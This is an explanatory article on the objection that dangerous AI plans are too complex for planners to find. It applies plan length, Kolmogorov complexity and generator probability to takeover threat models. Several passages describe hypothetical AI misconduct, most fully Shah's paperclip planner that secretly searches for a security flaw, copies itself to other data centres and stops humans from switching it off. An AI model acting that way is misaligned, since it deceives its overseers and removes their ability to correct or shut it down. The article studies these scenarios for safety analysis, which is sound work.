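# Does the complexity of dangerous plans make AI planners unlikely to produce them?

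## Planning systems and why they are thought dangerous

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by working out where they would lead. Chess programs and delivery-routing software both do this. Some researchers expect that much more capable AI systems will also plan, over a far wider range of actions, and several well-known arguments for catastrophic risk from AI start from that expectation. In these arguments, a system searches many possible plans for the one that best meets its goal, and that plan would be disastrous for people. One objection is that such a plan would be so elaborate that the search would hardly ever find it. Whether this objection is right depends a good deal on how a planner finds and compares plans.

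### The four steps of a planner

A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions as events unfold, meant to bring about a result. A planner generates candidate plans, predicts the result of each, scores those results, and executes the plan with the highest score.

Suppose a courier firm uses a planner to send one van to ten addresses. The planner first generates orders in which the van could visit them. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders, even before choosing streets, so a practical program may consider only some of them even for a job this small. The planner then uses a map and traffic data to predict when the van would reach each address. Next it gives each prediction a single number, the objective score. Say the firm counts one penalty point for every minute of driving and 30 for every late parcel, and the score is minus the total. A route with 370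 minutes of driving and two late parcels scores −430, and a route with 340 minutes and no late parcels scores −340. The planner sends the second route to the driver if no other route it considered scores higher.

Let G be the set of plans that the planner generates, W the model that predicts their results, and M the rule that scores those results. The planner carries out the plan p in G for which M(W(p)) is highest. It cannot choose a plan outside G, even one that would score higher. A result lowers a plan's score only if M has a term for it. Suppose G also contains a 305-minute route that saves time by parking across a hospital's ambulance entrance. W may predict that the entrance will be blocked, but M has no term for ambulances, so the route gets the highest score, −305, and the planner carries it out.

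Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this kind of reasoning "consequentialism", a usage unrelated to the moral theory of the same name. A chess program that searches far ahead is a consequentialist over a narrow domain. The courier's planner is also narrow, because its only actions are drives from one address to the next, and no ordering of ten addresses threatens humanity. The worry is about systems whose plans can cross domains. In Arbital's example, a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rented car that someone can drive to the supermarket for milk.

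### Why people might build planners, or get them by accident

Planners would be useful, so people have reason to want them. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that planning is a very general way to get a chosen result, especially in settings that are complex and new and leave little room for trial and error. Running a series of experiments and selling a product both involve such settings. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also lists economic value first among the reasons to expect goal-directed systems, as part of an argument she outlines in order to criticize.

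A planner could also arise without anyone designing one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes how. Developers train a system by adjusting it until it does well on a training objective, O, and planning ahead helps with many tasks. If the system has begun to plan using an internal metric, M, and high values of M coincide with high values of O during training, then planning by M scores well on O and training reinforces it. M can still differ from O. Suppose developers train a courier system on customers' ratings, and it comes to plan for the number of parcels marked as delivered. As long as every parcel marked as delivered has actually arrived, training would not reveal the difference.

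Gabriel and colleagues cite Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, for this account. His version appeared in 2022 as part of the forum post *Threat Model Literature Review*. In this field, a threat model is a story of how AI leads to catastrophe. In his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah divides such a story into a development model, which describes how people get to powerful AI, and a risk model, which describes how the AI then causes the catastrophe. For the classic picture of a goal-maximising machine, the slides include a risk model, in which the machine seeks power, survival and resources as part of its plan, but show two question marks in place of a development model.

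Shah's 2022 account treats training as a crude search over programs. The search starts with a neural network with random parameters, adds a little random noise to them, keeps the change if the network now does better on the training task, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Real training is much more sophisticated, but Shah claims that it will have similar safety properties. He assumes a large search with frequent, detailed feedback, a rich space of possible programs, and a task so hard that only programs with powerful abilities do well on it. Such a search would tend to find programs that plan, because planning helps them do well on the task.

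The resulting network would approximate the outcome of listing and scoring every plan, since actually doing so would take far too much computation. Shah marks the form of this approximation, and whether the argument still holds for it, as a key uncertainty. Much of the dispute over complex plans concerns this uncertainty, because a search that cannot consider every plan has to leave most of them out.

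Training may also not produce planners at all. *Threat Model Literature Review* calls for more argument on this point. Arbital notes that a system that has learned to play the video game Pong may simply repeat moves that won before, with no model of what happens when it moves the paddle. Carlsmith puts weight on usefulness, but he thinks the track record is quite poor for claims that a machine will need an ability because humans use it for the same task.

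### How a harmless goal can favour a harmful plan

A blocked ambulance entrance is a local harm. Gabriel and colleagues describe two properties of a metric that together lead to much worse harm. A metric is resource-unbounded if a system with far more money, power or energy could score far higher on it. It is misaligned if it differs a lot from how people would judge the outcome. The courier's score for one day's round ignores some things that people care about, but it is not resource-unbounded, because once the van has clear roads and no late parcels, more money would barely raise the score. If the metric were instead "parcels delivered over the next fifty years", and the planner had a bank account and could write code, more resources would nearly always raise the score.

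Shah's own illustration is a planner that scores plans by the number of paperclips they produce, a stock example in the field. He compares three plans:

- The system outputs a meaningless string of letters forever. This yields about zero extra paperclips.
- It orders a million paperclips with its designer's money. The planner predicts that the designers will then notice and switch it off, so the score is about a million.
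- It does whatever people ask while secretly searching for an unknown security flaw. With the flaw it breaks into other data centres and copies itself there. The copies work out how to stop humans from turning it off, and only then how to make paperclips most efficiently. The predicted number is astronomically large.

The planner picks the last of these plans, although its score doesn't reward harm to anyone. People want to use the world for things other than making paperclips, so a plan that leaves them in charge produces fewer paperclips.

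A dangerous plan is one that would do catastrophic harm if a system carried it out, whether or not harm is its aim. The paperclip plan with the copies is dangerous in this sense. It is also a takeover plan, meaning one in which an AI system gains irreversible control over humanity. Carlsmith writes of the permanent disempowerment of practically all of humanity. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised that to more than 10 percent. These are one person's rough estimates, and Gabriel and colleagues say there is no scientific consensus on the risk.

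A plan can be dangerous without involving takeover. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because medical trials on everyone are the fastest way to find a cure. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the much broader claim that most plans able to achieve certain extremely ambitious technical goals would kill everyone.

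Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few means, such as resources and survival, help with most goals. It implies that the highest-scoring plans for goals as different as making paperclips and delivering parcels would probably share several steps. Carlsmith takes his list of these means from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who built on earlier work by Steve Omohundro. The list also includes better cognitive abilities, better technology, and preventing others from changing one's present goals. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, since having more options makes it more likely that one of them leads to an outcome the agent ranks highly.

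OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, and neither team was rewarded for touching the objects in the environment. Both teams still learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps. The hiders even locked ramps they had no direct use for, so that the seekers couldn't use them. Carlsmith, who reports the case, adds that it is unclear how much planning the agents did. The example shows that, in a very simple world, the same resources can be useful for opposite goals.

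Thorstad objects to the step from "useful" to "pursued". He separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that certain means would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. The argument for takeover needs a third, stronger claim, that such agents would pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Applied to the planner, his objection concerns the scoring rule. If M penalizes harm to people heavily enough, the paperclip takeover scores very badly.

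Thorstad thinks that advanced systems may well have such scruples, since language models already show considerable moral understanding. He put a version of the cancer case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and it refused to consider infecting anyone. This is rather weak evidence, because a chatbot's response to a horrible plan that someone describes is a poor guide to which plan it would choose while pursuing a goal of its own. But the underlying point stands, and Carlsmith accepts a form of it. He agrees that under some faulty goals, any plan for seizing power would score low.

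Carlsmith also considers whether training might affect how a system generates plans, rather than how it scores them, by leaving it with habits that steer its search away from plans for gaining power. The system would then never consider such plans, even though its goals are faulty. This would be very good news, but he is doubtful. The same system would have a model of the world good enough to show how useful power is, and its search would have to skip over that fact every time, which he calls "a delicate dance".

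### Writing plans and acting on them

Carlsmith distinguishes writing out a plan from agentic planning, in which a system uses a model of the world to form plans that serve its objectives and then carries them out. A system like GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, generates a plan when it continues a prompt that announces an excellent business plan, but it doesn't do so in order to select outputs that promote its objectives. He allows that a text predictor might do some planning internally, even if its output doesn't show it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as an agentic planner even though it models only the Go board, while thermostats and forest fires don't count.

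A system meets the definition if people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it picks actions for their expected results. It need not store its goal as an explicit formula or list its plans one by one.

A system that only writes plans can also easily become part of a planner. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term strategy with several separate models. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and another generates plans that the first rates highly. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks for further systems. Together they form an agentic planner, although none of them is one by itself. Gabriel and colleagues define the assistants they discuss as systems whose function is to plan and execute sequences of actions for a user. Arbital points out that even a system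 that only answers questions offers less protection than one might hope, because many proposals for using one have people ask it for plans and then carry them out.

### The objection and the reply

No canonical paper states the objection from complexity, so readers have to assemble it from forum posts, comments and written dialogues. *Threat Model Literature Review* includes both the objection and a reply to it in one entry on its list of weaknesses in Shah's account.

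The complexity objection is that planners rarely produce dangerous plans because such plans are complex. Shah's takeover plan involves far more actions, and takes far more words to state, than printing nonsense or ordering paperclips, so a search is less likely to consider it. The planner cannot choose a plan that never enters G, however high that plan would have scored.

One reply to the complexity argument is that some dangerous plans are short and score highly, so complexity does not rule them out. The review adds that there are many such plans but gives no examples.

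## What makes a plan complex

The complexity objection needs a measure of complexity, and several are in use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI agents partly by how complex a goal they can pursue. They suggest measuring complexity by the number of steps a task takes, the length of the goal's shortest description, or its unpredictability, and they add that constraints make a goal more complex. These measures can disagree. For example, three lines of code can describe a plan with a million steps, and even a one-step plan can be unpredictable if it depends on ten chance events. Showing that dangerous plans are complex by one measure, and that planners rarely produce plans that are complex by another, therefore doesn't establish that planners rarely produce dangerous plans.

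### Four measures

Plan length, the number of actions in a plan, depends on what counts as one action. "Drive to the depot" is a single action for the courier's planner but hundreds of small ones for the driver. *On-the-fly Macros* (2008), a paper on automated planning, describes some plans that are exponentially long only "when measured in terms of the original operators", or basic actions.

Description length is the number of bits in the shortest statement of a plan in a given language. The usual formal version is Kolmogorov complexity. Let f be a programming language, so that running a program q in it prints f(q). The complexity of a string x in that language is then

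K_f(x) = min{ℓ(q) : f(q) = x},

where ℓ(q) is the length of q. Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, apply this to plans by taking x to be the list of actions that a plan produces from a given starting point. The measure picks up regularities that simple statistics miss. Their example is the endless sequence 1234567891011…, which has no apparent statistical pattern, although a very short program prints it.

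How much does the language matter? The invariance theorem puts a limit on it. There is a language φ such that, for any other language ψ and every string x,

K_φ(x) ≤ K_ψ(x) + c,

where c depends on ψ but not on x. One can think of c as the length of a translator from ψ to φ. For strings much longer than c the choice hardly matters, but c can be enormous. Suppose that ψ comes with a trained model of 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each. The translator might then need 1.6 trillion bits, and the theorem would allow a plan that takes one sentence in ψ to take 200 gigabytes in φ. One could even invent a language in which the single digit 0 stands for a complete takeover plan. So a claim about description length means little until someone fixes the language. For a planner, the natural choice is probably the stock of actions and concepts that it already has.

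No program can compute K for every string. Finding a short program that outputs a plan shows that the plan is simple, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is complex. The complexity objection, if it rests on description length, therefore needs more support than a failure to think of a short plan for takeover.

Generator probability, p, is the chance that a planner's generator, the part that proposes plans, will propose a given plan in one try. It can conveniently be expressed as −log₂ p bits. A plan that comes up in half of all tries is 1 bit, and one that comes up once in 1,024 tries is 10 bits. If the generator writes a plan one action at a time, p is the product of each action's probability given what came before, so the plan's bits are the sum of its actions' bits. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a product of this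 kind for language models.

For any generator, one can construct a code fitted to it that describes each plan in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the generator produces the plan. Both p and this description length depend on the generator as well as the plan, so retraining the generator can change p a great deal while the plan stays the same.

The last measure is the number of separate conditions that must hold for the plan to work. A bet that ten named football teams will all win on Saturday takes one action, can be described in one line, and would occur to plenty of people, but it has ten conditions. Conditions matter because the risks of failure compound. Counting them is a bit arbitrary, as counting actions is, since "the money arrives" could be one condition or five. Fallbacks also complicate the count, because a traveller who can take either of two trains needs only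 one of them to run.

### Long plans with short descriptions

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs need at least 1,048,575. Listing those moves by naming the peg each disc leaves and the peg it goes to takes about 2.7 million bits.

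A short rule generates the list. *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that tests language models on games, includes the standard version, which is to move all the discs except the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, then move the others on top of it. The same rule moves each smaller stack, down to a single disc. In the programming language Python, this takes about 70 characters, or 560 bits. Changing the 20 in the program to 64 keeps its length the same but raises the number of moves to about 18 billion billion. Meyerson and colleagues mention the legend in which monks are working through the 64-disc version, which would take around 585 billion years.

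A move in the middle can also be found without working through the earlier ones. A rule used in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) identifies the disc from the binary form of the move's number, which amounts to counting how many times the number divides evenly by two. 700,000 does so five times, so move 700,000 is of the sixth-smallest disc.

Researchers in automated planning have long studied such compact representations of plans. The oldest tool is the macro, a stored sequence of actions that a planner can use as if it were one action. A macro may contain other macros, as long as none contains itself, directly or indirectly. Jonsson (2014), in *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning*, gives an algorithm that stores recurring partial plans as macros. For some classes of problem, it finds and stores exponentially long plans using time and memory that grow only polynomially (no faster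 than some fixed power of the problem's size). In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the macros for 19 discs can be reused unchanged in the problem with 20.

Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, in *From Macro Plans to Automata Plans*, extend macros into what they call automata plans. An automaton here is a small routine with blanks to fill in, and it can branch on its input. For the Tower of Hanoi they need one routine per disc. Write M_n[x, y, z] for "move n discs from peg x to peg y via peg z". The routine is

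M_n[x, y, z] = M_{n−1}[x, z, y], then move disc n from x to y, then M_{n−1}[z, y, x].

Twenty such lines cover the whole plan, and each additional disc adds one line but roughly doubles the number of moves. The other examples are closer to ordinary plans. One routine delivers a package by calling a truck routine, an aeroplane routine and the truck routine again, with different places filled in each time. A plan that branches on what the planner observes can also be shortened if the same sub-plan appears on several branches.

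If an automata plan is small, a computer can read off its actions one after another, with only a short wait for each. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, automata plans are also strictly more compact than macro plans, since some very long plans have a small automata plan but no small macro plan. How complex a plan looks therefore depends on the language used to write it, even among formal planning languages.

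So a long plan can have a short description, but this doesn't mean that long plans usually do. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2014) describes a problem that we can picture as a counter with a lamp attached. Each action advances the counter by one and sets the lamp to on or off. The goal is to reach the top number, whatever the lamp's setting. A 20-bit counter takes 1,048,575 steps, the same number as the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. Each step allows two lamp settings, so there are 2^1,048,575 plans, all equally good. A few have short descriptions, such as "always leave the lamp off". But there are far fewer short descriptions than plans, so fewer than one plan in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list of lamp settings.

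Bäckström and Jonsson also show that some solvable problems, unlike this one, probably have no plan with a representation that is small and lets a computer look up any step quickly. Their proof depends on the same assumption in complexity theory. These results concern planning problems as a whole, and nobody has written takeover down as a problem of this kind, so they don't settle whether it has a compact plan. They do show that we can't infer from a plan's length alone that it has, or lacks, a compact representation.

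### What a trained generator finds easy

The counter also shows a problem with using generator probability. A generator that chooses each lamp setting by tossing a coin proposes any particular plan with probability 2^−1,048,575, yet every plan it produces works. The objection concerns how often a planner proposes some dangerous plan, so the relevant quantity is the total probability of all the plans that would work. The probability of one exact plan can be tiny without the total being small.

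The same thing happens with ordinary software. Suppose a language model writes a routine program of 5,000 tokens, the word fragments in which such models work, and the program's improbability averages 0.2 bits per token. That exact text then has a probability of 2^-1000, or 1,000 bits. Yet the model might write a working program nine times out of ten, because it can vary names, comments and the order of functions freely. The program is long and its description in plain code is fairly long, but writing such a program is routine for a model trained on many similar ones.

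How a planner organises the work can change p just as drastically. The leading reasoning models of 2025 could usually list the moves of the Tower of Hanoi for up to five or six discs, and after that their success rate fell to zero. If a generator gets each move right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the full list for 20 discs costs about 15,200 bits. Meyerson and colleagues split the task so that each call to a language model handled one move, and they took further samples until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. In their simplified model, with a single wrong answer competing against the right one, the right answer wins with probability

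1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^k),

where q is the chance that one sample is right. With q = 0.99 and k = 4, the whole list comes out correct about 99 percent of the time, which is a cost of roughly 0.02 bits. Their actual system, MAKER, completed the million-move task without an error.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a generator that can write code has an easier route, because it can just write the program. If it writes the program correctly nine times out of ten, the plan takes 0.15 bits to specify.

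### Naming a result and planning it

The words "take control" describe the goal of a takeover, not a plan for one. In Bäckström and Jonsson's definitions, a planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of available actions, and a test for whether a state meets the goal. A plan is a sequence of those actions in which each is possible when its turn comes and the last leads to a state that passes the test. "Take control" supplies only the test, and a vague one. Likewise, "get the discs onto the third peg" states only a goal, whereas the three-step rule determines every one of the million moves.

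One could blur this distinction by combining the problem statement with a general program that lists all the problem's solutions. Bäckström and Jonsson observe that this pair represents every plan for the problem and is barely longer than the problem itself, but they call the observation trivial and not very useful. Picking one plan from the list takes an index number, and in the counter example the index alone needs 1,048,575 bits.

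Kolmogorov complexity does not exclude this trick, because it ignores how long a program runs. A short program can print the best reply to every possible chess position by brute-force search, so the full table of replies has a short description, even though no computer could finish running the program. This is why Bäckström and Jonsson also ask how quickly one can extract the next action. They show that if a single algorithm could quickly produce the actions of a working plan, one after another, for every solvable planning problem, then P would equal NP. That would mean every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few computer scientists believe. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem in which the plan's first action reveals whether the puzzle has a solution, so finding even that action can be as hard as determining whether the puzzle is solvable.

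A fair test of a short plan is whether the planner can use it to work out, in a reasonable time, what to do now with the actions it already has. The answer depends on the planner. "Set up a web server" is only a goal for most people, but it is close to a single action for an experienced administrator, who has already put in the effort to learn the routine. Similarly, "take control" would be a plan for a system that had a practised routine for doing so, though no system is known to have one.

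A harmless plan can also have a longer description than a harmful one. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post written as a dialogue, one speaker argues that pursuing a goal by whatever means work takes few bits to specify, while human values take many. He concludes that most plans that would succeed at something hard, such as curing cancer, gather resources in ways that are unfriendly to people. Those few bits describe a way of choosing plans, so they are enough only for a reader who can already work out the steps. But his argument does apply to restrictions, because adding "and harm nobody" to a plan makes its description longer and usually adds conditions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise count "achieve X without letting Y happen" as more complex than plain X.

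### Leaving details for later

Many sensible plans leave things out on purpose. A commenter on the dialogue points out that a plan for a chess game would be too large if it listed a reply to every possible move. If the opponent has about 30 legal moves each turn, a table covering 20 turns needs around 3.5 × 10²⁹ lines. The commenter suggests a plan like "open with pawn to d4, observe the board position ...".

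A longer comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* makes the same point about scientific research. Writing out in advance what to do after every possible experimental result would take an enormous decision tree, and the planner would have to think through results that never occur. "Reasoners are a way of compressing plans", the commenter writes, since "do some science and digest the actual results" can replace the whole tree. The shorter plan leaves the difficult part to the reasoner that will fill in the rest, so anyone who wants to know whether the plan is safe has to examine that reasoner.

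Other commenters discuss whether a perfect chess book of normal length could enable a beginner to beat the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. One is sure it couldn't, because the beginner would still have to calculate variations and would still blunder. Another thinks the ideal book might teach a hundred new concepts that make positions much easier to read. They disagree about how much a short text can leave to its reader. Another suggestion is that a writer who could predict Carlsen perfectly would need only half a page of moves, which the beginner could follow without skill. That plan is short by most measures, but it has a condition for every move, because one unexpected reply makes the rest useless.

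It seems legitimate for a planner to leave details for later when it has good reason to expect that it will manage them. A strong chess program has good reason, because it has a record of games and its evaluation of a position forecasts how well it will do from there. The early steps also have to suit the later ones. A climber who puts off thinking about the last hundred metres may reach an overhang there and realise that the whole ascent was on the wrong ridge.

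A version of this problem has occurred in planning software. Since the 1970s, some planners have first made a rough plan for the most important goals and then refined it, which often works well. Bäckström and Jonsson describe an earlier algorithm that chose the levels of detail automatically. It succeeded on many examples, but on some problems it produced exponentially long plans even though short ones existed.

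Shah's paperclip takeover plan is easy to propose because it leaves so much for later. In particular, it doesn't specify how the copies would stop humans from turning the system off, which is probably the hardest step. But the plan's objective score is astronomically large only if the world model W predicts that the copies will succeed. If that prediction is based on good evidence about what the copies can do, the outline is a real plan with a short description. If W simply assumes success, the high score is unjustified. In both cases, some of the difficulty has moved from the generator to the prediction, and the copies still have to do the planning that the outline skipped.

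### The cases compared

The entries for the paperclip takeover are rough judgements, and the "high" probabilities assume a generator that knows the field in question.

| Case | Plan length | Description length | Generator probability | Separate conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 20 discs | 1,048,575 moves | About 70 characters of Python | Almost zero move by move at 99% accuracy; high if the generator writes the program | Almost none |
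| A random plan for the counter with a lamp | 1,048,575 steps | About a million bits | 2^−1,048,575 for that exact plan; 1 for some working plan | None |
| Routine program of 5,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | Fairly long in plain code | Tiny for the exact text; high for some working version | A few, such as the right software being installed |
| Full table of best chess replies | A few dozen moves in one game | Short if running time is ignored; astronomical if written out | Practically zero as a written table | None, since it covers every reply |
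| "Make a good move, then plan again" | A few dozen moves in one game | One sentence, for a reader that can play chess | High | The player must find a good enough move each turn |
| Fixed list of moves against a predicted opponent | A few dozen moves | Half a page | Low, unless the generator can predict the opponent | One for every reply |
| Bet on ten football teams | 1 action | One line | High | 10 |
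| "Take control" | No actions given | Two words, but only for the goal | High for the words | Unknown until someone supplies the actions |
| Paperclip takeover, as outlined | Unknown, probably very large | A few sentences, with the hardest part left out | Fairly high for the outline; unknown for a detailed version | Several, including a usable flaw, no detection, and copies that can finish the plan |

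## The complexity objection, premise by premise

The complexity objection is a reply to a claim about what most successful plans are like. Rob Bensinger makes this claim directly in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He asks readers to imagine picking a plan at random from all the plans that could be written in some existing formal language, weighted by length. Commenters take this to mean that shorter plans are more likely to be picked. The reader knows only that carrying out the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond present human abilities, such as fast whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain that works as the original does. Bensinger says that pressing a button to execute this plan would very probably kill everyone.

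Bensinger allows that some successful plans are harmless, but he thinks the vast majority are not, for three reasons. First, whole-brain emulation is so hard that success usually takes knowledge and technology that would also be enough for many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps that gather as many resources as possible and remove potential threats. Third, people are in the way, because their bodies, food, water and air are resources, and because they could build a rival AI with a different plan.

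In Raemon's 2022 dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalized version of the alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a similar argument. This character thinks that seeking resources takes few bits to specify and human values take many. He applies this to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. A hopeful researcher might ask the oracle for 100 plans to cure cancer, expect about half of them to be reasonable, and throw away the unfriendly ones. The Wentworth character replies that most plans don't work, that most of those that do work involve seeking power, and that most ways of seeking power are unfriendly to human values. If, say, only one working plan in 2⁴⁰ were friendly, a researcher who read one plan per second would need about 35,000 years to read that many. The researcher would also have to recognise the friendly plan.

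A commenter on Bensinger's post doubts that lethal plans dominate in this way. The commenter guesses that Bensinger expects them to dominate because seizing control of everything makes success nearly certain, so a takeover plan has many variations that also work. But the commenter replies that this only matters if the plan isn't too complex to begin with. A fully worked-out takeover plan might easily be more complex than a harmless plan for the same goal, and a weighting that favours simple plans would then count against the takeover plan.

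Another commenter expects the short plans that succeed to consist mostly of running a very powerful AI and following its output. On this view the random-plan claim is close to circular, because the danger comes from the kind of AI the claim was supposed to be evidence about. Bensinger answers that this just adds a step to the explanation of how the plan kills people. That seems logically right, but it makes the claim less useful as evidence about planners that can't run such an AI.

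### Four premises

The objection can be broken down into four premises:

1. Search rarely produces complex plans.
2. Dangerous plans are complex.
3. Simpler harmless plans score well enough for the planner to choose them.
4. Complex plans lose score because they are likely to fail.

The conclusion that planners rarely produce dangerous plans doesn't require all four premises, but some of them must be quite strong.

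If search rarely produces complex plans, and every dangerous plan is complex, then search rarely produces dangerous plans. This is valid without any claim about scores. For a single try by the generator,

P(dangerous) ≤ P(complex) + P(dangerous and simple).

The last term is zero if every dangerous plan is complex, but it may not be small if only nearly all of them are. Suppose there are a trillion complex takeover plans and one simple one, and the generator proposes the simple one once in every hundred tries. Then it proposes a dangerous plan at least that often, however rarely it proposes the others. The short-plan reply is about this term.

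"Complex" must also have the same meaning in both premises. If it means that the generator seldom proposes the plan, then search rarely produces complex plans by definition, and the objection depends on showing that dangerous plans are complex in this sense for the planner in question. If it means plan length, the first premise is doubtful, as the Tower of Hanoi program shows. Even if the generator rarely proposes dangerous plans, the conclusion depends on how many tries the planner can make. A generator that proposes a dangerous plan once in a million tries has up to a 1 percent chance of proposing one in ten thousand tries.

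The objection faces a further problem when the task is hard. Suppose every plan that would cure cancer is complex. A planner that rarely produces complex plans will then usually fail to cure cancer, which is reassuring only as long as people accept the failure. Developers who want a cure would improve the planner, or run it for longer, until it found a plan that worked. The danger then depends on how many of the working plans are dangerous, and we can't infer that from the rarity of complex plans in general. So for the objection to hold for hard tasks, there must also be a harmless plan that is simple enough for the planner to find and good enough for it to choose.

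How well a harmless plan must score depends on how the planner chooses. Some planners might consider simpler plans first and stop at the first one whose score passes a threshold. If a harmless plan passes, these planners stop before they reach the dangerous plans, which are more complex. Other planners pick the highest-scoring plan in G, so a harmless plan has to beat every dangerous plan that the generator has proposed. The premise that harmless plans score well enough could be taken to mean that one does, but then it would simply assert the conclusion for planners of this kind.

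The premise about failure is meant to support the objection here. Suppose a planner scores each plan by its expected number of paperclips, which is the number the plan would yield if it worked multiplied by its chance of working. Ordering a million paperclips works nine times out of ten, so it scores 900,000. A takeover would yield 10³⁰ paperclips, so it scores 10²⁴ even if the planner gives it only one chance in a million. The order would win only if the takeover's chance of success fell below about 10⁻²⁴. If paperclips beyond the first ten million didn't count, the takeover would score just 10 and the order would win.

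Even a planner that considers every plan will avoid takeover if takeover plans are complex, complexity makes them likely to fail, and a harmless alternative scores well. But the penalty for likely failure has to be larger than the reward for success, and this depends on the metric as much as on the plan. The planner's world model W also has to predict that the plan is likely to fail. If W overestimates the chance that long plans succeed, the takeover plan keeps its high score.

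Each of these arguments depends on the premise that dangerous plans are complex. Without it, a simple dangerous plan could be easy to find, likely to work and higher-scoring than any harmless one.

### A toy count

A numerical example helps clarify the disagreement about weighting by simplicity. Suppose that some language can state a harmless plan for a task in 30 bits and a takeover plan for the same task in 50 bits, and that each plan gets a weight of 2^−bits. These lengths are far shorter than real plans would need, but the comparison depends only on the difference between them. The harmless plan has a weight of 2⁻³⁰ and the takeover plan has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, a ratio of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. It would therefore take more than a million 50-bit takeover plans to equal the weight of the one harmless plan.

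With H harmless plans and T takeover plans of these lengths, the chance that a random draw yields a takeover plan, given that it yields one or the other, is

T / (T + 2²⁰ × H).

This is about 0.1 percent with one harmless plan and a thousand takeover plans, and about 99 percent with ten harmless plans and 2³⁰ takeover plans.

Twenty yes-or-no details are enough to produce a million variants of the takeover plan. If the plan works equally well whichever of two servers the system copies itself to first, that detail gives two versions of the plan, and 20 such details give 2²⁰. Together, these versions have the same total weight as one 30-bit plan, so in effect only the 30 bits that have to be right count against the takeover. This is the commenter's point about variations, but it also applies to harmless plans. If five bits of the harmless plan make no difference, it has 32 versions, and the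 number of takeover plans needed to match them rises to about 34 million.

The count so far includes plans that would fail. Bensinger considers only plans that succeed, which we can represent by multiplying each plan's weight by its probability of success. If a harmless plan succeeds with probability s_h and a takeover plan with probability s_t, the number of takeover plans needed to balance one harmless plan becomes 2²⁰ × s_h / s_t.

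| Chance that the harmless plan works | Chance that the takeover plan works | Takeover plans needed to balance one harmless plan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1,048,576 |
| 90% | 1% | About 94 million |
| 1% | 90% | About 11,700 |
| One in a million | 90% | About 1.2 |

Success rates can therefore shift the count in either direction. If the takeover plan usually fails, as the fourth premise of the objection implies, it needs even more variants. But a single takeover plan can match a harmless one that is 20 bits shorter if the harmless one almost never works. This may be true for a goal like whole-brain emulation, which Bensinger chose because it is so hard, but it is surely not true for ordering paperclips. The commenter makes the related point that simpler non-lethal plans may be likely enough to succeed that they are still favored.

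I have been assuming, for the sake of the example, that the harmless plan is the shorter one.

The Wentworth character argues the reverse. Adding "and harm nobody" to a plan in plain text takes 15 characters, or 120 bits at eight bits per character, which divides the plan's weight by 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶. But in a language where the word for "buy" already excludes theft and fraud, the harmful plan would need the extra words.

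Both sides can be right about different plans. Some plans are harmless because they do very little, like ordering paperclips, and these tend to be short. Others are harmless only because they include restrictions, without which they would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and the restrictions make them longer. A plan that does little is enough for an easy task, but a hard enough task may leave only the longer kind of harmless plan.

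The count is also very sensitive to the choice of language. The 20 bits that decide it amount to two and a half characters of text, and changing the language can alter description lengths by far more. Bensinger says his claim holds in any existing formal language, but he doesn't estimate a plan's length in any of them.

### From chess to taking over the galaxy

The dialogue was prompted by discussions between MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher. Ngo tested its argument by replacing "cure cancer" with a series of other tasks: win a chess game against a grandmaster, write a Shakespeare-level poem, solve the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem in mathematics), found a billion-dollar company, found a ten-trillion-dollar company, take over the USA, solve the alignment problem, and take over the galaxy.

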